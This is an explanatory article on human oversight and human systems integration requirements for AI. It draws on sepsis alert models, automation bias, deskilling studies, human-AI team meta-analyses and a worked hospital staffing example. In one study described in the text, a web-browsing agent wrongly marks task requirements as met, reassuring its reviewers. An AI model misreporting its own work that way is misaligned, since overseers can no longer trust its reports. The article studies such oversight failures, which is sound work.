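# Human systems integration and human factors requirements in AI regulation and standards

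## What human systems integration and human factors requirements are

Human systems integration is the engineering practice of designing a system together with plans for the people who will run, use and maintain it. The plans cover how many people there will be, what skills and training they need, how much work the system gives them, and what could injure them or others. Armed forces developed the practice for buying weapons and vehicles. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long required related evidence, usually under the name "human factors". AI laws now require some of it too, mostly under the name "human oversight".

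A hospital might buy an AI system to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. One such system is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic Systems. Its second version was running in 731 US hospitals by August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and it raises an alert if the score is above the hospital's threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They measured how well the scores separate patients who later develop sepsis from those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model reached between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat its predecessor at every site.

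A buyer could reasonably be pleased with that figure, but it doesn't measure most of what decides whether patients do better: who reads the alert, how many alerts come in a shift, what the nurse knows about the system's limits, and who is responsible at night when the doctor on call is three wards away.

Wong and colleagues did go further than most technical tests in measuring the number of alerts. With the threshold set to flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case arising in the next 12 hours. A second validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, gave the model a score of 0.86 when it was judged once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately, which is closer to how a nurse encounters it. Judged by prediction, the model also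 produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts how the University of Michigan paused an earlier version in April 2020 after nurses reported too many alerts. Covid-19 had just filled the wards, and the study notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources.

A hospital has to choose who receives the alert. UC San Diego, which used a different sepsis model, chose nurses because they open patients' charts often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and can miss a notice that appears only in an open chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts to physicians, and that the ideal recipient remains unclear. Handling the alerts is a new task for nurses and takes time from their other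 ones.

Staff also need to know the model's limits. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan fell within this period. A nurse who does not know about it may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, a study across six hospitals, recommends training on the specific system and role, so that nurses know when to question an output, override it or call for help. This advice is based on nurses' reports, not on a demonstrated effect on patients. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinion, found that nurses and doctors regard the final decision as the clinician's own, but this attitude does not determine which clinician is responsible on a given night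 shift.

The purchase may still be justified. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that one health system had an inpatient death rate of 1.21% after building the Epic model into its clinical workflow, compared with the 1.82% expected from earlier data. The comparison covers about four months at one organisation and cannot rule out the effect of other changes there, but it is a reason to take such systems seriously. Systems that test well can also fail in use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of factors in the clinics' surroundings that researchers discovered only in the field.

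### Two overlapping practices

Human factors engineering means designing equipment, interfaces and tasks to fit what people can perceive, decide and do. For a hospital alert, it covers the wording, where the alert appears and how many clicks it takes to answer.

Human systems integration is wider. The US Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, defines it on its page *Human Systems Integration* as a "systems engineering process and program management effort" spanning seven domains, one of which is human factors engineering. HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, calls it an "umbrella" discipline that coordinates the specialists in each. (Engineers often shorten the name to HSI, which nuclear regulators use for something narrower, the human-system interface.)

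The difference matters most when the cause of a problem lies outside the interface. Suppose night nurses keep missing alerts. A human factors engineer can make the alerts clearer, but that will not help much if each nurse covers too many patients. In that case, the people who set staffing levels need to be part of the design discussion.

The seven domains, applied to the hospital, are these:

- Manpower: how many people the system needs. Are there enough nurses at night to answer the alerts?
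- Personnel: what skills and experience those people must bring. Can a temporary nurse, new to the ward, judge which alerts to pass on?
- Training: what they must learn, and how they keep it fresh. Does everyone know about the first-hour gap?
- Human factors engineering: how displays, controls and tasks fit human abilities. Can a nurse see why the score rose?
- Safety and occupational health: how the system could cause accidents, injury or illness. Could false alerts lead to needless treatment, or wear out the staff?
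- Force protection and survivability: how people stay protected, and able to carry on, under attack. The civilian equivalent is loose, but a hospital does need a plan for the night a cyberattack takes the system down.
- Habitability: the living and working conditions that keep people fit for the job. Does another alarm make a noisy ward harder to work in?

Dividing the work into domains is of little use unless the specialists work together. The Department of War treats the domains as interdependent and uses human systems integration to manage trade-offs among them, aiming to improve the whole system's performance and lower its lifetime cost. For instance, a lower alert threshold catches more sepsis but takes more nursing time, which a hospital will overlook if it considers only the model's accuracy.

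The list of domains partly reflects how armies organise themselves. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, notes that other organisations count and name the domains differently. The British defence standard, for example, has a social and organisational domain but no separate one for habitability. The British list may suit a hospital better, since much there depends on whether a nurse feels able to wake a doctor.

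Human factors engineering grew out of research during the Second World War, when psychologists in Britain and the United States studied why trained crews made mistakes with equipment that worked properly. Alphonse Chapanis, working for the US Army Air Forces, found that bomber pilots were retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, because the two controls were alike and sat side by side. His remedy was to give the knobs different shapes. But improving a cockpit does not ensure that an army has enough people able to fly and repair the aircraft. The US Army took up that problem in the 1980s with a programme called MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration). The idea then moved into general defence acquisition policy, which now directs programmes to begin human systems integration planning in the early stages. Policy did not guarantee good results, and in 2003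 the Patriot missile system attacked friendly aircraft.

The practice is much less common outside defence. The National Academies found in 2022 that its use in designing teams of people and AI had been limited, largely because companies were developing AI in fields that did not customarily apply it.

### Who makes the system and who uses it

Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The law's 2026 amendments did not change either definition, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page. In the sepsis case,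 the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built its own model and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

The provider and the deployer each control part of what the seven domains cover. The provider controls the alert's design and knows most about where the model fails, while the deployer controls staffing, shifts and most of the training. Neither can answer all the nurse's questions alone, so rules that bind only one of them are likely to leave some unanswered.

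Human oversight is the legal and technical arrangement by which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, override or stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*), although amendments have postponed the high-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. A nurse with this bias might treat a patient because of a score that the bedside signs contradict, or stop looking for sepsis in patients the system has not flagged. The law requires providers to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of this tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and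 the context of use. In the hospital, that context would include the 30 alerts and the shortage of staff at night.

### Laws, standards, guidance and contracts

The hospital can face requirements about people from several kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can enforce it.

The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) defines a technical standard as a specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use and with which compliance "is not compulsory".

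Authorities issue guidance to explain how they interpret the law or to make recommendations. The European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system, for instance, are "not legally binding", according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies often follow guidance anyway because it shows how the authority is likely to judge them.

A procurement condition is a term that a buyer writes into a contract, and it binds the seller who signs. SAE International's *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019) takes effect largely through such conditions. It sets out how US defence contractors and their subcontractors should run a human systems integration programme, with adjustments for the contract's phase and the programme's complexity. The standard is voluntary, but contractors must follow it if their contract incorporates it. The hospital could also set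 a procurement condition, for example by making part of the payment depend on a trial with its own night staff.

EU law can also give legal weight to voluntary documents called harmonised standards. These are European standards that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then show that the product does not conform. The Commission has requested harmonised standards on subjects including human oversight.

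Companies therefore have good reason to follow a harmonised standard closely, and its exact wording can matter more to an engineer than the wording of the law. But the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", in the words of the provision on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page. If a standard covered only how to stop the sepsis system, following it would create no presumption that nurses can interpret the scores correctly, which Article 14 lists separately.

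### Process, design and performance

Laws, standards and contracts also differ in what they require. A process requirement prescribes an activity. For example, the provider might have to do a task analysis, which breaks down what the nurse must perceive, decide and do after an alert, and how quickly. A design requirement prescribes a feature, such as a stop function. A performance requirement prescribes a measured result, for example that nurses detect a stated share of the system's errors in a realistic trial.

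Legal scholars make nearly the same distinctions under other names. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) analyses rules that require firms to plan towards a public goal but let them choose how to reach it, and contrasts these with the more traditional technology-based and performance-based rules. *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* separates rules that require an action, such as using a hazard sign in a set colour scheme, from rules that require a result. That framework can also include a general duty or liability, which targets the final harm and leaves the organisation to decide how to prevent it. Under this approach, the hospital would receive no instructions about alerts, but would face a lawsuit if a patient died.

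Design requirements are the easiest to check. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system stops, but this test does not show whether a nurse with eight other patients would notice a problem and press it. Process requirements cover more, because a competent task analysis would identify that risk. They also suit new technology for which nobody yet knows the right features. However, a company can do the analysis and file it without changing anything.

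Performance requirements come closest to what the patient needs. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, describe them as generally accepted best practice in rulemaking, but observe that agencies often fall back on design standards. This is understandable for AI systems, because someone has to choose the measure, set the pass mark and pay for a trial with real users. The result also may not hold at other sites. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. Those figures describe only the model, but the hospital needs to know the joint human-AI performance, meaning how well nurse and model find sepsis together, which depends on the ward's staffing and training.

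## How people perform when they supervise automated systems

Psychologists worked out most of the reasons why supervision fails long before hospitals had AI alerts. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about process plants and flight decks, by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She observed that designers tended to see operators as unreliable, automated as much as they could, and left operators the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks. Operators get less practice and know less about the current state of the plant. They also take control only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

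Forty years later the human factors researcher Mica Endsley extended the argument to machine learning in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She argued that the old problems remained and that AI added new ones, because a learned system has no written rules that a user could study and may change after people have got used to it. The first of the paper's five ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", describes the chatbots of early 2023 and has dated. The other four get worse as systems improve. People find it harder to understand how a more capable system works, to see its limits and to notice that they have lost track of events. The more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

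### Loss of vigilance

Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance from around 1950, which showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Detecting rare faults therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. One traditional way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

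Many AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or booking tickets, ask the user's permission before they act. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses this as "approval fatigue". Two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, have identified it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

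*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. These figures do not measure how well approval works overall, because reports of mishaps cannot show how often it prevents one. Anthropic's usage data, which the *Singapore Consensus* also cites, suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which could be a sensible way to use limited attention.

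### Automation bias

Psychologists divide errors caused by automation bias into two kinds, a distinction missing from the AI Act's wording. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a nurse treats a patient because of a mistaken score. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which errors of omission were the main problem. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose code the researchers had prepared. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake on an unusual input. Although the researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, participants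 fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the fix rate. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

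Participants in the experiment looked harder right after a visible failure. They caught half of the silent defects that came straight after one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but a drop is what Bainbridge would have predicted. The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain.

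A better display does not necessarily make supervisors much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the final study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used either the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps, or a new one that also set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new display, they found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

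Judging from the published averages, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks reassured people even when the agent had wrongly marked a requirement as met.

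### Losing situation awareness and taking over late

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who control a process by hand build this awareness as they work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks this awareness, and researchers call such an operator "out of the loop".

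Endsley summarises the research as an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and take over successfully. One study she cites found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem can kill people, but they do not show that automation made flying more dangerous overall, because nobody can list the accidents it prevented.

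People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they proved to be when tested. She cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. Both may be true, because a driver with free hands can look around more at some moments and lose focus at others. But drivers who do not notice that they have lost focus will not know when to pay more attention.

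Operators need time to rebuild their picture of the system, and an emergency may not give them any. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who must act at once has only minimal information to act on. Automatic control can make matters worse by compensating for a fault until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Manual shutdown is feasible when operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, but a failure that develops within a few seconds requires a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build a plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The Patriot crews of 2003 were supervising a largely automatic system under this kind of time pressure.

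HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* recommends that designers allow people enough time to take over from an automated system, including time to recover from lapsed vigilance and low engagement as well as time to decide and act.

### Anchoring on the machine's suggestion

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first tend to start from it. Endsley describes how people anchor on a recommendation and then look for information to agree or disagree with it, which invites confirmation bias. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by citing the agent's "reasonable" process.

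Anyone who treats human review as a second, independent check may underestimate how many errors get through. Suppose an AI system errs in 2% of cases and a nurse working alone would err in 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.2% of cases. But a nurse who starts from the system's answer is most likely to be wrong when the system is wrong, so the true figure could be much closer to 2%. Asking her to record her own judgement first would make the check more independent, but the work would be done twice.

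### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected skills to fade without use. She also worried that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to monitor an automated plant, who had once run it by hand.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021. After the introduction, whether an examination used AI depended on its date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations without AI, they found at least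 one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

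Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% without AI in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. It is at least as plausible that a change in patients or workload lowered detection both with and without the tool. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

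A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists had similar rates of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm across the three phases (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). Among the seven inexperienced ones, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the start. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

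Pedersen and colleagues point to a design difference that may reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish result, if AI caused it, may therefore reflect a temporary drop in effort or attention. Other work is also mildly reassuring. A three-year Japanese study led by Okumura, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed, found that detection without AI held up, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six people. On present evidence, hospitals have more reason to worry about how experienced staff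 perform when the AI system is down than about permanent damage to their skills. It is still largely unknown whether people who have never worked without AI develop the same skills.

### Whether the pair beats either alone

All these mechanisms reduce joint performance, but the knowledge that people bring improves it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured the net effect across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

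The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
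| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. If they are right, oversight works best with reviewers who could do the job well themselves, and becomes harder to staff as AI becomes better at the job than they are.

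A much larger follow-up did not support the hope that newer systems would do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, had noted that the earlier analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. For the follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experimenters had tested the AI by itself, and the results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

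*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gain 16 to 24 percentage points when they work with AI, compared with working alone. The meta-analyses also find gains on that comparison, so the results do not conflict. More interestingly, people gained even on problems that the AI could not solve by itself.

The relevant comparison depends on the alternative. A hospital that would otherwise rely on its nurses alone should care whether the AI improves their work, and on average it does. If the AI would otherwise act alone, the reviewer has to improve on the AI, and on average reviewers have not. In the follow-up, results were better on both measures when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits the rest of the evidence, since people who do part of the work stay in practice and keep track of what is happening.

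### When review removes more errors than it adds

A short calculation shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer detects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that every detection corrects the error and every wrongful override creates one. The share of cases still wrong after review is then

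e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In 10,000 cases with e = 2%, d = 50% and f = 1%, the system makes 200 errors and the reviewer corrects 100. But the reviewer also overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which creates 98 new errors, so the total falls only from 200 to 198.

The next table gives the errors that remain, out of the original 200, for other reviewers.

| Errors detected (d) | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 2% |
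|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170 | 258 | 356 |
| 50% | 110 | 198 | 296 |
| 90% | 30 | 118 | 216 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors still makes things worse at f = 2%, because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones. Review reduces errors only if the remaining share is smaller than e, and rearranging that condition gives

f/d < e/(1 − e)

In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. At e = 2% and d = 50%, f must stay below about 1.02%. If the supplier then improves the system so that e falls to 0.5%, the limit drops to about 0.25%. A reviewer still at f = 1% would raise the number of errors from 50 to about 125. Because errors would also be rarer, research on vigilance suggests that the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

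In the web-browsing experiment, participants using the old display caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 right ones, so d was about 54% and f about 8%. At those rates, review helps only if the system is wrong more than about 13% of the time. These estimates are rough because the sample is tiny, and people would probably reject fewer answers if they knew that most were right, but f is clearly worth measuring.

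The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they rarely do equal harm. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, while an unnecessary blood test is usually a nuisance. If a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrongful override, review is worthwhile when k × e × d is greater than (1 − e)f. With k = 10, the reviewer who catches half the errors could wrongly override up to about 10% of correct outputs and still do more good than harm.

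Choosing which cases people review can help more than urging them to concentrate. Suppose the system can flag 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 160 of the 200 errors. If the original reviewer checked only those cases, they would correct 80 errors and create about 8, leaving roughly 128 errors instead of 198 for a tenth of the work. However, no one would check the other 40 errors, which the system failed to flag. Agents that flag irreversible actions, an option in the *Singapore Consensus*, similarly select cases for review, but by potential harm instead of likely error.

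## How a human systems integration programme works

Whether human review removes or adds errors depends partly on how many alerts will come, how long each one takes and who will be free to act. A hospital can estimate these factors in advance, and a human systems integration programme does so while there is still time to change the design or staffing.

DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (April 2022), sets the requirements for US defence programmes. Programme managers must carry out human systems integration from the first user requirements until the system's disposal. They must analyse and document trade-offs among the seven domains and involve specialists in the groups that write the programme's documents. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) gives more detailed advice.

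The programme manager controls the budget and makes most of the decisions. Specialists in each domain carry out the analyses, and a human systems integration practitioner works out how a choice in one domain affects the others. At fixed points, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme may enter its next phase.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it | Who decides |
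|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management plan | User requirements, a profile of future users, problems with the old system | Planned studies, budget, specialists, a process for handling risks | Programme manager and practitioners | Programme manager, with review at milestones |
| Function allocation | Everything the system must do | A split among people, equipment and software | Human factors engineers and programme manager | Programme manager |
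| Task analysis | The functions given to people | Time, information, skills and conditions for each task | Human factors engineers | Programme manager |
| Human error analysis | Task analysis, data on errors | Likely errors, their probabilities, remedies | Human factors and safety specialists | A manager senior enough for the hazard |
| Workload and staffing model | Task times, expected conditions | Workload and manpower estimates | Manpower and human factors specialists | Programme manager, who reports staffing to manpower authorities or, for the largest programmes, the Pentagon's cost office |
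| Training strategy | Task analysis, staffing, users' existing skills | Training plan, materials, simulators | Training specialists | The armed service's higher headquarters |
| User testing | Measurable requirements, trained and typical users | Measured performance, a list of problems | Development testers, then operational test agencies | Milestone decision authority |
| Risk management | Test results, incidents, changes to the system | Redesign, new procedures or more training | Programme manager's staff | A manager senior enough for the hazard |

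Suppose a hospital with 240 inpatients wants to use a sepsis alert system at night. All the numbers in this example are invented, although a few are close to published ones. Thirty nurses each look after eight patients on a 12-hour shift. One doctor answers sepsis calls and already has six hours of other work. A project manager acts as programme manager, and the chief nurse and medical director together act as the milestone authority.

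### The plan and the users

A defence programme should have its human systems integration plan in place before full engineering development begins. One of the first inputs is a "target audience description", a profile of the abilities of the people who will use the system when it enters service. As far as possible, designers should not demand skills that these people lack. The Department of Defense also wants the plan to call for studies to identify the operations with the highest risk of skill decay.

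In the hospital, the profile shows that 8 of the 30 nurses on a typical night come from an agency, and some of them have never used the hospital's records software. Under the plan, the hospital pays for 30 days of a human factors specialist's time and frees three nurses to help. The plan also sets a pass mark: 80% of true alerts must lead to a bedside assessment within 30 minutes. The chief nurse and medical director approve the pass mark before any results come in, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to choose one the system already meets.

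### Dividing and timing the work

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. Most of it is easy here, since the software calculates the score, the nurse examines the patient and the doctor decides on treatment. It is less obvious who should notice that a score is unreliable because a newly arrived patient has no blood count yet. Nurses could learn to check, but on a busy night some would forget. The project manager gives the job to the software, which will mark such scores as provisional.

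The human factors specialist then analyses the tasks left to people. The Department of Defense wants analysts to quantify tasks where possible, include maintenance work, and update the analysis as the design changes. The specialist watches nurses for three nights and finds that an alert takes a nurse 12 minutes: two to open the record, six at the bedside, and four to write up the result and call the doctor if necessary. If the nurse calls, the doctor spends 15 minutes on it.

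The hospital expects 60 alerts a night, two of them for patients who are developing sepsis. That is 30 alerts per case, within the range that Wong and colleagues measured. Sixty alerts take 12 hours of nursing time, or 24 minutes per nurse, which seems manageable. But if nurses pass on half of the alerts, the doctor gets 30 calls, which take seven and a half hours. Added to the doctor's existing work, that makes 13.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. A clearer screen might save each nurse a few minutes, but it would not reduce the doctor's workload.

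### Estimating errors and peaks

In the next step, human reliability analysis, analysts estimate how likely people are to do what the system needs in a given time and under realistic conditions. They list the errors that could occur in each task, including omissions, wrong actions and failed attempts to recover. They must also explain how the system will catch each error or limit its effects.

The hospital's specialist estimates that nurses will overlook or postpone 10% of true alerts, that they will misjudge 10% of the septic patients they examine, and that the doctor will come too late in 20% of the remaining cases. The share of true alerts that lead to timely treatment is then

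0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

So about 35 patients in 100 would not get timely treatment even though the software had correctly flagged them. The multiplication treats the three failures as independent, but a busy night makes all of them more likely, so the result would be worse then. The project manager therefore has the system send any alert unanswered after 15 minutes to the ward's senior nurse.

Programmes also model workload over time, because averages don't show peaks. Suppose 40% of the alerts arrive in the four hours after the evening blood results. The doctor would then get 12 calls, or three hours' work, on top of two hours of other duties. With five hours of work to do in four, some patients would wait however well the nurses performed.

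### Trading one domain against another

No single domain can settle the hospital's problem. The Department of Defense gives a similar example from maintenance, where cutting staff can increase the need for training because the job becomes more demanding for the people who remain. The practitioner works out these effects for each option, and the manager chooses between the options.

The project manager wants the doctor's workload below ten hours, to leave room for breaks and emergencies. The specialist compares these options:

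| Option | Alerts per night | Nursing hours | Calls to doctor | Doctor's total hours | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 60 | 12 | 30 | 13.5 | Late treatment |
| Higher alert threshold | 30 | 6 | 15 | 9.75 | More missed cases |
| Train nurses to pass on a third of alerts, not half | 60 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 600 hours of training |
| Merge repeated alerts | 40 | 8 | 20 | 11 | May hide a patient's decline |
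| Dedicated sepsis nurse | 60 | 10 | 15 | 9.75 | Nearly three full-time posts |
| Training and merging together | 40 | 8 | 13 | 9.3 | Both of the costs above |

Three options meet the limit. Raising the threshold needs no new staff or training, but the system would catch perhaps 1.5 cases a night instead of 2, so every second night one more patient would depend on staff noticing the illness without an alert. A dedicated nurse avoids that loss, but filling one 12-hour post every night takes 4,380 hours a year, and the other nurses would get less practice at recognising sepsis. The project manager chooses to combine training and merging, provided that a sharp rise in a patient's score always triggers a new alert. The doctor would then have about 3.3 hours of work in the busy four hours.

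With less to do, the doctor might be late in only 10% of cases, and the share of true alerts leading to timely treatment would rise from 65% to 73%. Suppose the finance director then proposes cutting the night staff from 30 nurses to 24 because the system has reduced nursing time. Each nurse would have ten patients and would more often be at another bedside when an alert came. If nurses then missed 20% of true alerts instead of 10%, the share would fall back to 65%. To keep it at 73% with the smaller staff, the hospital would have to hand more of the work to software or find another way to reduce the nurses' workload.

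The Department of Defense warns that a manager who relies on new software to save staff should have an alternative ready in case the software doesn't work as well as expected. It also cautions that programmes cannot keep sacrificing habitability to other goals without eventually harming performance. Night nurses' breaks would be easy to sacrifice in this way, because losing them isn't recorded as an expense.

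### Training and testing

The training has to be ready before the final test, because the people in the test should have had the same preparation as later users. The Department of Defense advises managers not to rely on the manufacturer to work out what people must learn, and tells them to secure the rights to copy and change the training materials. Both points apply to the hospital, because the supplier can explain the score but does not know whom to call at night, and the hospital will need to revise the course whenever its procedures change.

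The hospital plans four hours of training for each of its 150 nurses. They learn when scores are unreliable and practise deciding which patients need a doctor. Twice a year they also assess simulated patients with the system switched off, because the skill they are most at risk of losing is recognising sepsis without an alert.

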